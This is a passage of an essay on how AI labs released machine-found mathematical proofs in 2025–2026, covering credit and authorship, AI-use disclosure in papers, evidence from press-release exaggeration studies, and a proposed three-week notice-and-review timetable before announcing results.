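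The authors worked as individuals, not as representatives of Columbia or MIT, so it is unclear which institution would investigate an authorship dispute.

### Academics as explainers and shepherds

David Turturean proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture using a non-public Anthropic model and a system built at the company Physical Superintelligence. The conjecture implies that an ordinary computer can efficiently imitate a large class of quantum algorithms on most inputs. The proof then reached a second group, four academics at MIT and Stanford, who wrote about it on simpler terms.

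Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) call their paper, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, an exposition. They name Turturean as the discoverer and state that neither company paid them. They prove a numerically weaker version of the result to make the main ideas clearer.

A reader can see who found the proof and who explained it, and there is no payment to worry about. But Blanc and colleagues do not intend to publish the exposition in a journal or at a conference, so they may get little credit for it under traditional hiring standards. Four researchers can accept that occasionally, but the arrangement would not be enough for hundreds of AI proofs a year.

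On 26 October, OpenAI released three results in mathematics, computer science and physics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", each organising a group to understand one of the results, and the shepherds recommended a different release strategy for each. This arrangement involved more people than Anthropic's and let specialists influence the release. But OpenAI was still the only named author, so the experts who understood the work were not responsible for it.

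One of OpenAI's three results refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The company dated its manuscript 17 October and revised it on 25 October, so experts had at most nine days to examine it before the release.

A paper by Claude giving a faster 3-SAT algorithm appeared on the preprint server Hexagon on the same day as OpenAI's announcement. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a more elementary refutation in November. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites all three without assigning credit among them.

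### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic's next major announcement had no academic author. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge posted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on a personal website on Friday 20 November, as Lean code instead of a traditional paper.

The code runs to 17 million lines. Reading it at one line a second without stopping would take more than six months. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge abandoned the 250,000-page written version, calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

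Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that by Saturday independent mathematicians had run several Lean proof-checkers on the released code and confirmed every step. Using several programs guards against a fault in any one of them. People still had to compare the theorem in the code with the Riemann hypothesis, but that part is short.

The fast check shows that a lab no longer needs weeks of confidential review to confirm that such a proof is correct. But the proof still needed a clearer explanation, since experts could not follow Alpöge's outline of the argument.

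Priority caused little difficulty. OpenAI had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in October, but nobody else had announced the full result. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, the New York University professor involved in September's dispute with OpenAI, also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Williams describes it as stronger than OpenAI's. Buckmaster was a full partner in that project and already knew Alpöge, a lab employee.

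### Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP on one day

Three days later, on 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture compares two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly even for large tables, but the best known method for the permanent takes roughly twice as much work with each extra row.

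Valiant conjectured that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent. Researchers write this as VP ≠ VNP and regard it as an easier relative of P ≠ NP. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow called it the most important result in the field so far that year.

Anthropic published first, proving that for a table with *n* rows the circuit must have at least about 2 to the power (log *n*)^(4/3) parts, ignoring a constant in the exponent. OpenAI's proof, released later that day, has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial, but Anthropic's is stronger. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, noted that both proofs came with Lean code and that the techniques looked similar.

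A Czech news report, miho's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), described the proofs as independent. Their different bounds are consistent with that. The timing is harder to interpret, because OpenAI may have finished its proof earlier and released it when Anthropic's appeared. Dated records from both companies would help clarify this. Either way, the companies published separately, and mathematicians can cite both proofs.

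Anthropic credited its 70-page paper claiming to prove VP ≠ VNP solely to Claude. The Lean version of the proof has about 73,000 lines. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that the company said no human mathematician had checked the proof, though its researchers had helped with the presentation. This was a big change from seven weeks earlier, when Anthropic had given the 3SUM algorithm to two academics before publishing anything.

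Six days after the release, Daniel Lowengrub, an outsider who had worked on the problem in graduate school, began explaining the proof in a detailed guide, *Understanding the VP ≠ VNP Proof* (2026). The guide reduces the argument to a simply stated theorem about networks, although proving it requires advanced new techniques. The Lean code did not include such an explanation, and readers got one because someone happened to have the background and interest to write it.

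### Academics who start with a public model

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted another major result on 23 November without first being chosen by a lab. They found a linear-time method for building a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The method uses no randomness, and researchers had looked for one like it for decades. Dana Moshkovitz had spent about two years on the problem.

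Aaronson reports that the three used GPT-6.2 Astra, a public model, and wrote that it had generated the paper's main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified, simplified and clarified the proof. Their role was similar to Alman and Vassilevska Williams's, but the three did not need an invitation from a company. Access to a good public model therefore avoids several of the problems with joint release.

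On 16 November, OpenAI announced free access to ChatGPT for up to 200,000 researchers. Its *Broadening access to AI for scientists* offers 50,000 new grants, first come, first served, each covering a researcher and up to two collaborators. By default, OpenAI does not train on data shared through the programme. This matters because Buckmaster and Andreas Thom had asked what happened to their drafts and chats.

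The grants provide ChatGPT Plus, though, not the internal models behind OpenAI's largest releases. They should help researchers who could not afford a subscription, but they will not give academics the same access as a lab's own staff.

### What the Harvard summit recommended

The Harvard summit on 22 and 23 October addressed how universities should reward people who work with AI or follow up on its results. One of its five working groups discussed collaboration between universities and AI labs. Harvard CMSA recommends long-term partnerships guided by mathematicians, with particular attention to students. It also wants departments to make it easier for people to move between universities and companies, through flexible leave, joint appointments and internships.

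Joint appointments would give more academics access to internal models, but those academics would then have an employer with an interest in how the results are received. Universities would need to settle who owns the work and what their staff may criticise. Opening a partnership to applications would be fairer than privately approaching two specialists, but hard to do without revealing the result.

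The participants proposed that hiring departments accept explanatory videos and other evidence that an applicant can communicate mathematics. During the transition, departments might also accept research statements without future plans, so that applicants wouldn't have to list problems that a model could solve before they started the job.

The participants also recommended specifying each person's role on large projects, as laboratory scientists do. They suggested that authors who use a theorem cite whichever references will help the reader most. Someone who relied on the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem could then cite Blanc and colleagues' exposition, and hiring committees would see that people had used the exposition. The discoverer might receive fewer citations, which matters less to a company than to a postdoc.

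Departments can adopt some of these ideas immediately, but adoption is voluntary. The participants also wanted to preserve ways of contributing to mathematics without AI, because otherwise a researcher's career could depend on AI access that companies control.

### Journal rules and the rise in disclosure

arXiv still bars AI authors, so a paper signed only by Claude has to appear elsewhere, as the 3-SAT paper did. Since late 2025, after language models made review articles and position papers easy to produce, arXiv's computer science section has also required them to pass peer review before it accepts them. That rule does not cover papers with new theorems.

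Journals' rules on disclosure vary more than their rules against AI authors. Kretschmer wants detailed disclosure to be compulsory and argued that researchers should treat it as part of their work instead of an extra chore.

Researchers at Peking University found that only 76 of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 disclosed the use of AI writing tools, even though 70% of journals had clear rules. According to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed*, only one in 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use disclosed it.

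Tara Abrishami of Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints on arXiv that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August (*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, 2026). By late November the share was about half, according to Quanta Magazine, which also used Epoch AI's data.

Authors may be acknowledging help with English, references or code, so this does not mean that AI proved half of the new theorems. In August, only 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution, about a quarter of those that acknowledged any use. If the same fraction of acknowledgments were for substantial contributions in November, the figure would be about 12%, but models improved quickly that autumn, so the actual share may be higher.

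Researchers have tried other ways of counting. Martin (2026) separates papers that disclose any AI use from those that disclose AI writing, and gives every paper a score from 0 to 21 for features typical of machine-written text. The score may catch authors who hide their AI use, but it can also flag people whose own writing has these features. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) describes a smaller, manual survey of every new paper in two areas of mathematics during one week in September. De Bie also wanted to write to some of the authors about their duty to report their methods.

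The most useful statements describe what the model did. *Entropic rates from eigenfunction structure for ×2 ×3* (2026) reports that its authors used four versions of Claude to rule out wrong ideas, keep track of constants and find typos. They wrote the manuscript themselves and had Claude check it after every line. Epoch AI's headline figure counts this paper the same way as one whose main theorem came from a single prompt.

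## Whether labs should notify and consult academics before release

Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams had time to rework Claude's 3SUM algorithm before the public saw it. Henry Yuen had about two days with OpenAI's quantum proof. The companies made these choices case by case because no rule applied. The advisory group's guidelines don't require a lab to notify anyone or wait for outside review. The working group behind the Leiden Declaration went slightly further, listing "external pre-submission review" among the standards that mathematical societies might set for automated results.

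Notice and review are separate requests. Notice can be a two-line email stating the theorem and the release date. Review requires the full manuscript, enough time to read it, and a reader the lab does not control.

### The argument for notice and review

The argument has four premises:

1. Specialists can often find a false claim or a missing citation quickly, and a lab can fix it more cheaply before the publicity than afterwards.
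2. An unexpected announcement does more harm than an expected one to people working on the same problem, especially students.
3. A lab profits from a strong claim, so it should not be the only judge of its own result.
4. A short delay with a fixed end costs everyone else little.

If all four are true, a lab should tell the affected researchers and obtain an independent review before it announces a result.

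The disputes of 2026 support the first premise well. Miller dated his complaint about the sphere-packing proof 3 August, the day a friend showed him the release, and had found the problem by the second page. One day's notice to him or Henry Cohn could have been enough to catch it before release. Corrections made after release don't always reach the original announcement. For example, Google DeepMind's 2023 page still credits the A-Lab with more than 41 new materials.

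One example for the second premise is a doctoral student who has proved half of a conjecture when a lab publishes the whole proof. Anything the student posts afterwards will look derivative. With two weeks' warning, the student could post the partial proof first, and its date would show that the work was independent. The Harvard summit advised hiring committees to value partial progress that overlaps with AI results, and they would need such evidence to do so. The warning would not keep the thesis problem open, but it would give the student and their adviser time to change the plan.

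Labs also need to consider people who are not obvious rivals. Both of September's fluid results drew on Luis Martínez-Zoroa's ideas. "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," he told Quanta Magazine. OpenAI mentions only Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge in its account of whom it contacted beforehand.

The third premise does not require anyone to be dishonest. OpenAI wrote that its goal in releasing the Navier–Stokes proof was "to report on the substantial progress of our AI models". A company with that goal has a reason to choose the most impressive accurate description, and sometimes has a reason to choose an inaccurate one. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise.

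### What studies of press releases found

The best evidence on how institutions describe their own research comes from health science. In *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with the peer-reviewed paper it promoted, and did the same for the 668 news stories that resulted. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went beyond the paper.

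| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the press release had it | News stories with it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger claim about cause, based on a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Results from animals or cells applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Universities seemed to gain little news coverage by exaggerating. Of the press releases that made exaggerated causal claims, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, though the study could not rule out a modest benefit. It also could not prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since reporters may have picked it up in interviews with the same scientists.

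*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a later randomised trial by some of the same researchers. Nine British press offices sent the researchers 312 press releases just before issuing them, and the researchers randomly chose which ones would receive suggestions. Some suggestions matched the main claims to the strength of the evidence, and others added a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The control group received only a harmless synonym change, and every office was free to refuse.

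Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of news stories when the researchers had tried to align the press release's claims with the evidence, and in 52% when they had not. The difference was small partly because many of the other press releases were already cautious, and because press offices rejected the suggested change to the main claim in 24 of 59 cases. When the researchers instead grouped the press releases by their final wording, the gap was much larger, at 60% against 32%. But that comparison was not randomised, and studies that get careful press releases may differ in other ways. Neither comparison showed that better-aligned claims reduced news coverage.

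Press offices may also respond to criticism. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that causal overstatements became less common after the 2014 study of health news, though other changes in the same years may have contributed.

All of this evidence concerns health research, and AI labs may behave better or worse than universities. The labs' announcements probably influence the news at least as much as universities' do, because few reporters can read the proofs. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that OpenAI announced September's result on a call with reporters before the proof was public. The reporters on that call therefore had no paper to send to a specialist.

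The studies also suggest that reviewers should see the draft announcement along with the manuscript. The medical researcher Ben Goldacre responded to the 2014 findings by proposing that journals treat press releases as part of the scientific publication, with references and accountable authors, according to the Science Media Centre's *Bad media releases to blame for media’s exaggerated reporting of health findings*. At an AI lab, such a review would have shown August's "no progress" claim to someone who knew the 2016 and 2019 papers on sofic groups. In the trial, press offices voluntarily accepted 35 of the 59 suggested changes to main claims, which gives some reason to think this would work.

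### The case against, and the replies

Delaying a release withholds knowledge that other people could use. By 1 August, ten weeks after it announced the unit-distance proof, OpenAI could list five papers that had followed from it. One showed that another well-known conjecture, the sum-product conjecture, is false for real numbers. Another month of private review would probably have delayed all five. But Erdős posed the unit-distance problem in 1946, so waiting another two or three weeks adds little. People still working on the problem lose most by not knowing, and advance notice reaches them sooner than a surprise release would. The delay needs a fixed end, or a lab could use review as a reason to withhold a result for months.

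Private notice also favours insiders. Thomas Bloom and Will Sawin both reviewed the unit-distance proof before it was public, and both co-wrote the sum-product paper. They are excellent mathematicians who might have written it anyway, but others did not get the same head start. A lab can reduce this advantage by publishing the theorem's statement and the release date when it sends the private notices. It can also ask reviewers to hold back follow-up papers until other people have had the proof for a week or two, though this is a real sacrifice for reviewers and a reason to pay them.

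Publishing the statement makes it more likely that a competitor will get there first. Labs will take this objection most seriously, and recent events support it. Once Alpöge knew which problems to try, he solved half of OpenAI's August list with Claude in a day, and OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes in 88 hours after hearing a rumour. Silence offers limited protection, though. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that rumours were circulating among mathematicians before September's announcement too.

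The lab can protect its claim by publishing a digital fingerprint of the manuscript, a short code that a standard program calculates from the file. Changing even one comma changes the code. When the lab later releases the file, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the lab had that exact text when it published the fingerprint. The First Proof organisers did something similar when they posted encrypted answers. Under present customs, however, priority belongs to whoever publishes first, so the fingerprint helps only if mathematicians agree to honour it. The fingerprint also doesn't show that the proof is correct.

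Reviewers are scarce, and most work for nothing. First Proof needed about 30 referees for ten problems and four AI systems. Labs can afford to pay referees when a result was expensive to find. If two referees each charged $10,000 for two weeks' reading, their fees would add 1% to the cost of a $2 million search, and OpenAI says it spent several million dollars on Navier–Stokes. For one of August's proofs, which cost about $200 to find, the same fees would be 100 times the cost of the search. As proofs get cheaper, review becomes most of the cost of a trustworthy result, and labs will be more tempted to skip it. Payment also gives referees a reason to please the lab, so a mathematical society or research institute should choose them and pass on the money.

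A lab can't get referees for everything, even with a generous budget. Assigning two referees to each group of results in October's release would have required 744 reports. A lab can still notify hundreds of people in a day.

 

The lab has to choose which results to send for review. It could send those it plans to publicise and those without a Lean proof, have referees check a random sample of the rest, and label everything else as unreviewed.

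Notifying academics creates some work for them, as Yuen found when a write-up arrived in a busy week. A lab should therefore not expect a reply, and should never say it consulted anyone who didn't reply.

### Software flaws, embargoes and physics collaborations

Computer security has the most developed system for giving notice. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details after a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw. If they meet the deadline, the team normally waits until 30 days after the fix to publish, so that users can install the update. In July 2025 it also began announcing, within about a week of each report, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire.

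AI labs could copy the fixed deadline used for disclosing software flaws, which stops the software's maker from delaying publication forever and the flaw's finder from publishing without warning. But software flaws are kept secret because their details help attackers, whereas most theorems endanger nobody, so 90 days would be far too long. A software maker can also use the time to repair the flaw, while a mathematician can't undo someone else's solution to their problem. The comparison fits best when a result breaks encryption that people use. The lab should then warn those who depend on the encryption and give them time to replace it.

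Journals such as *Nature* and *Science* send papers to journalists several days before publication, under an embargo that bars coverage until a set time. This gives reporters time to call outside experts. Journalists who break an embargo risk losing early access to later papers, but rival AI labs have no such access to lose. At the Olympiad in 2025, for example, OpenAI was not bound by the announcement date given to other companies. An embargoed paper has also normally passed peer review, and embargoes help reporters rather than researchers working on the same problem.

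Large physics collaborations review their own work thoroughly. At ATLAS, an editorial board follows each paper, and the whole collaboration can comment on the draft before it goes to a journal. Physicists also often settle their method before they look at the part of the data where a discovery would appear, so that they can't adjust it to get the answer they want. A lab could similarly record its list of problems before running the model, which would make the number of attempts it reports more believable.

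But everyone in a collaboration shares the credit for a discovery, and a lab's staff may also own shares in the company. Even careful internal review can fail. In 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced, after months of checks, that neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light. The main cause turned out to be a badly connected fibre-optic cable. CMS, a separate team with its own detector, gave ATLAS a further safeguard and announced the Higgs boson on the same day. For a proof, the nearest equivalent is an outside referee, or Lean if only correctness needs checking.

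### Notice and corrections, July 2025 to November 2026

The table uses "none reported" where neither the lab nor the press mentioned anyone or anything, which does not prove that there was none.

| Announcement | Outsiders who knew, and for how long | Checks before release | Changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Olympiad, July 2025 | An IMO Board member, by OpenAI's account; shortly before | Three former medallists, chosen by OpenAI | None reported |
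| Google DeepMind, Olympiad, July 2025 | The IMO, which the company had officially entered | IMO coordinators | None reported |
| OpenAI, ten Erdős problems, October 2025 | Bloom, who ran the site, had no warning of the claim | None reported for the claim | OpenAI's staff withdrew the claim within days |
| OpenAI, First Proof, February 2026 | None reported | Experts commented on some proofs | OpenAI cut its count from six to five within a week |
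| OpenAI, gluon formula, February 2026 | Academic co-authors, throughout | The co-authors | None reported |
| OpenAI, unit distance, May 2026 | Nine mathematicians; probably several days to two weeks | The same nine | None to the proof reported; a reviewer criticised the citations |
| OpenAI, ten results, August 2026 | Yuen, Francesco Fournier-Facio and a few others; one or two days | Lean; no completed outside review reported | OpenAI removed the "no progress" claim and revised a chapter |
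| Anthropic, zeta function, August 2026 | None reported | Staff mathematicians and Lean | Anthropic posted a revised paper |
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge; two days | Lean | None reported |
| Anthropic, 3SUM, October 2026 | Alman and Vassilevska Williams; since September | The same two, who wrote the paper | None reported |
| OpenAI, 722 manuscripts, October 2026 | The advisory group, on the release process; about two weeks | Lean for about 45% of papers | Three withdrawals, 14 revisions and 13 citation updates |
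| OpenAI, three results, 26 October 2026 | Expert "shepherds"; at most nine days for one result | The shepherds' groups | None reported |
| Alpöge of Anthropic, Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | None reported | Lean | None reported |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, VP ≠ VNP, November 2026 | None reported | Lean | None reported |

At first sight, early review seems to have worked. Outside specialists had more than a day or two to review DeepMind's Olympiad solutions, the gluon formula, the unit-distance proof, the 3SUM algorithm and probably the three results of 26 October. None of these led to a reported withdrawal. The withdrawn claims and manuscripts all came from releases that had no full outside review.

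Those five releases contained only seven results, which is too few to support that conclusion. At October's first-day withdrawal rate of about 0.4%, seven unreviewed papers would have about a 97% chance of no withdrawals. Even if the true rate were five times higher, the chance would be about 86%. The Navier–Stokes, Riemann and VP ≠ VNP proofs had no outside review, and no corrections to them have been reported either, probably because Lean had checked them.

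Labs also decide which results to send out, and they may choose the ones they trust most. Famous results attract more readers, who find more mistakes. The November proofs had been public for only a few weeks by early December, so readers may not have found the missing citations yet.

Notifying academics before release would have helped most with mistakes of wording and credit, which formal proof in Lean does not check. The Erdős claim, the "no progress" claim and the missing sphere-packing citation were all mistakes of this kind.

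The unit-distance case shows that a lab must also leave time to act on what reviewers find. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the reviewers wrote their comments without OpenAI's direct involvement. The complaint about citations came out on the same day as the paper it criticised. Requiring a review would not have fixed those references unless the lab also had to answer the criticisms before publishing.

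### A three-week timetable for one result

Suppose an internal model proves a conjecture about networks in a 40-page paper. A professor posed the conjecture in 2011, another mathematician proved a special case in 2019, and a doctoral student is working on the general case.

| Day | What the lab does | What other people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Publishes a fingerprint of the manuscript and starts the Lean proof | |
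| 3 | Finishes the Lean proof; publishes the theorem's statement and a release date of day 21; emails the professor, the mathematician and the student, and names an employee they can contact | A mathematical society sends the manuscript and draft announcement to two paid referees |
| 10 | Answers the referees' questions | The student posts the half of the proof they already have |
| 14 | Starts revising the paper and announcement | The referees report a missing reference and object to the phrase "no progress since 2011" |
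| 18 | Returns the revised texts and cites the student's preprint as concurrent work | The referees check the changes |
| 21 | Publishes the paper, the Lean code, the prompts and the attempt count | The referees publish signed comments |

The three-week period is a judgement based on the unit-distance review, which probably took two weeks or less for a shorter proof. A 250-page manuscript would need longer. The lab should set the date at the start so that an impatient executive or a slow referee can't move it later.

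If a competitor publishes a proof on day 8, the lab can immediately release its own, marked as not yet reviewed. The fingerprint will show that the lab had finished its proof by day 0. The referees can publish their comments when they are ready. If no suitable referee is free, the lab should still publish on day 21 and state that nobody outside the lab has checked the paper.

Without a Lean proof, the lab should not publish the theorem's statement on day 3. It should tell the three researchers privately that it has a possible proof and wait for the referees before saying more in public. If the referees then find a serious gap, the lab must tell the researchers the same day, because the student may already have started looking for another thesis problem.
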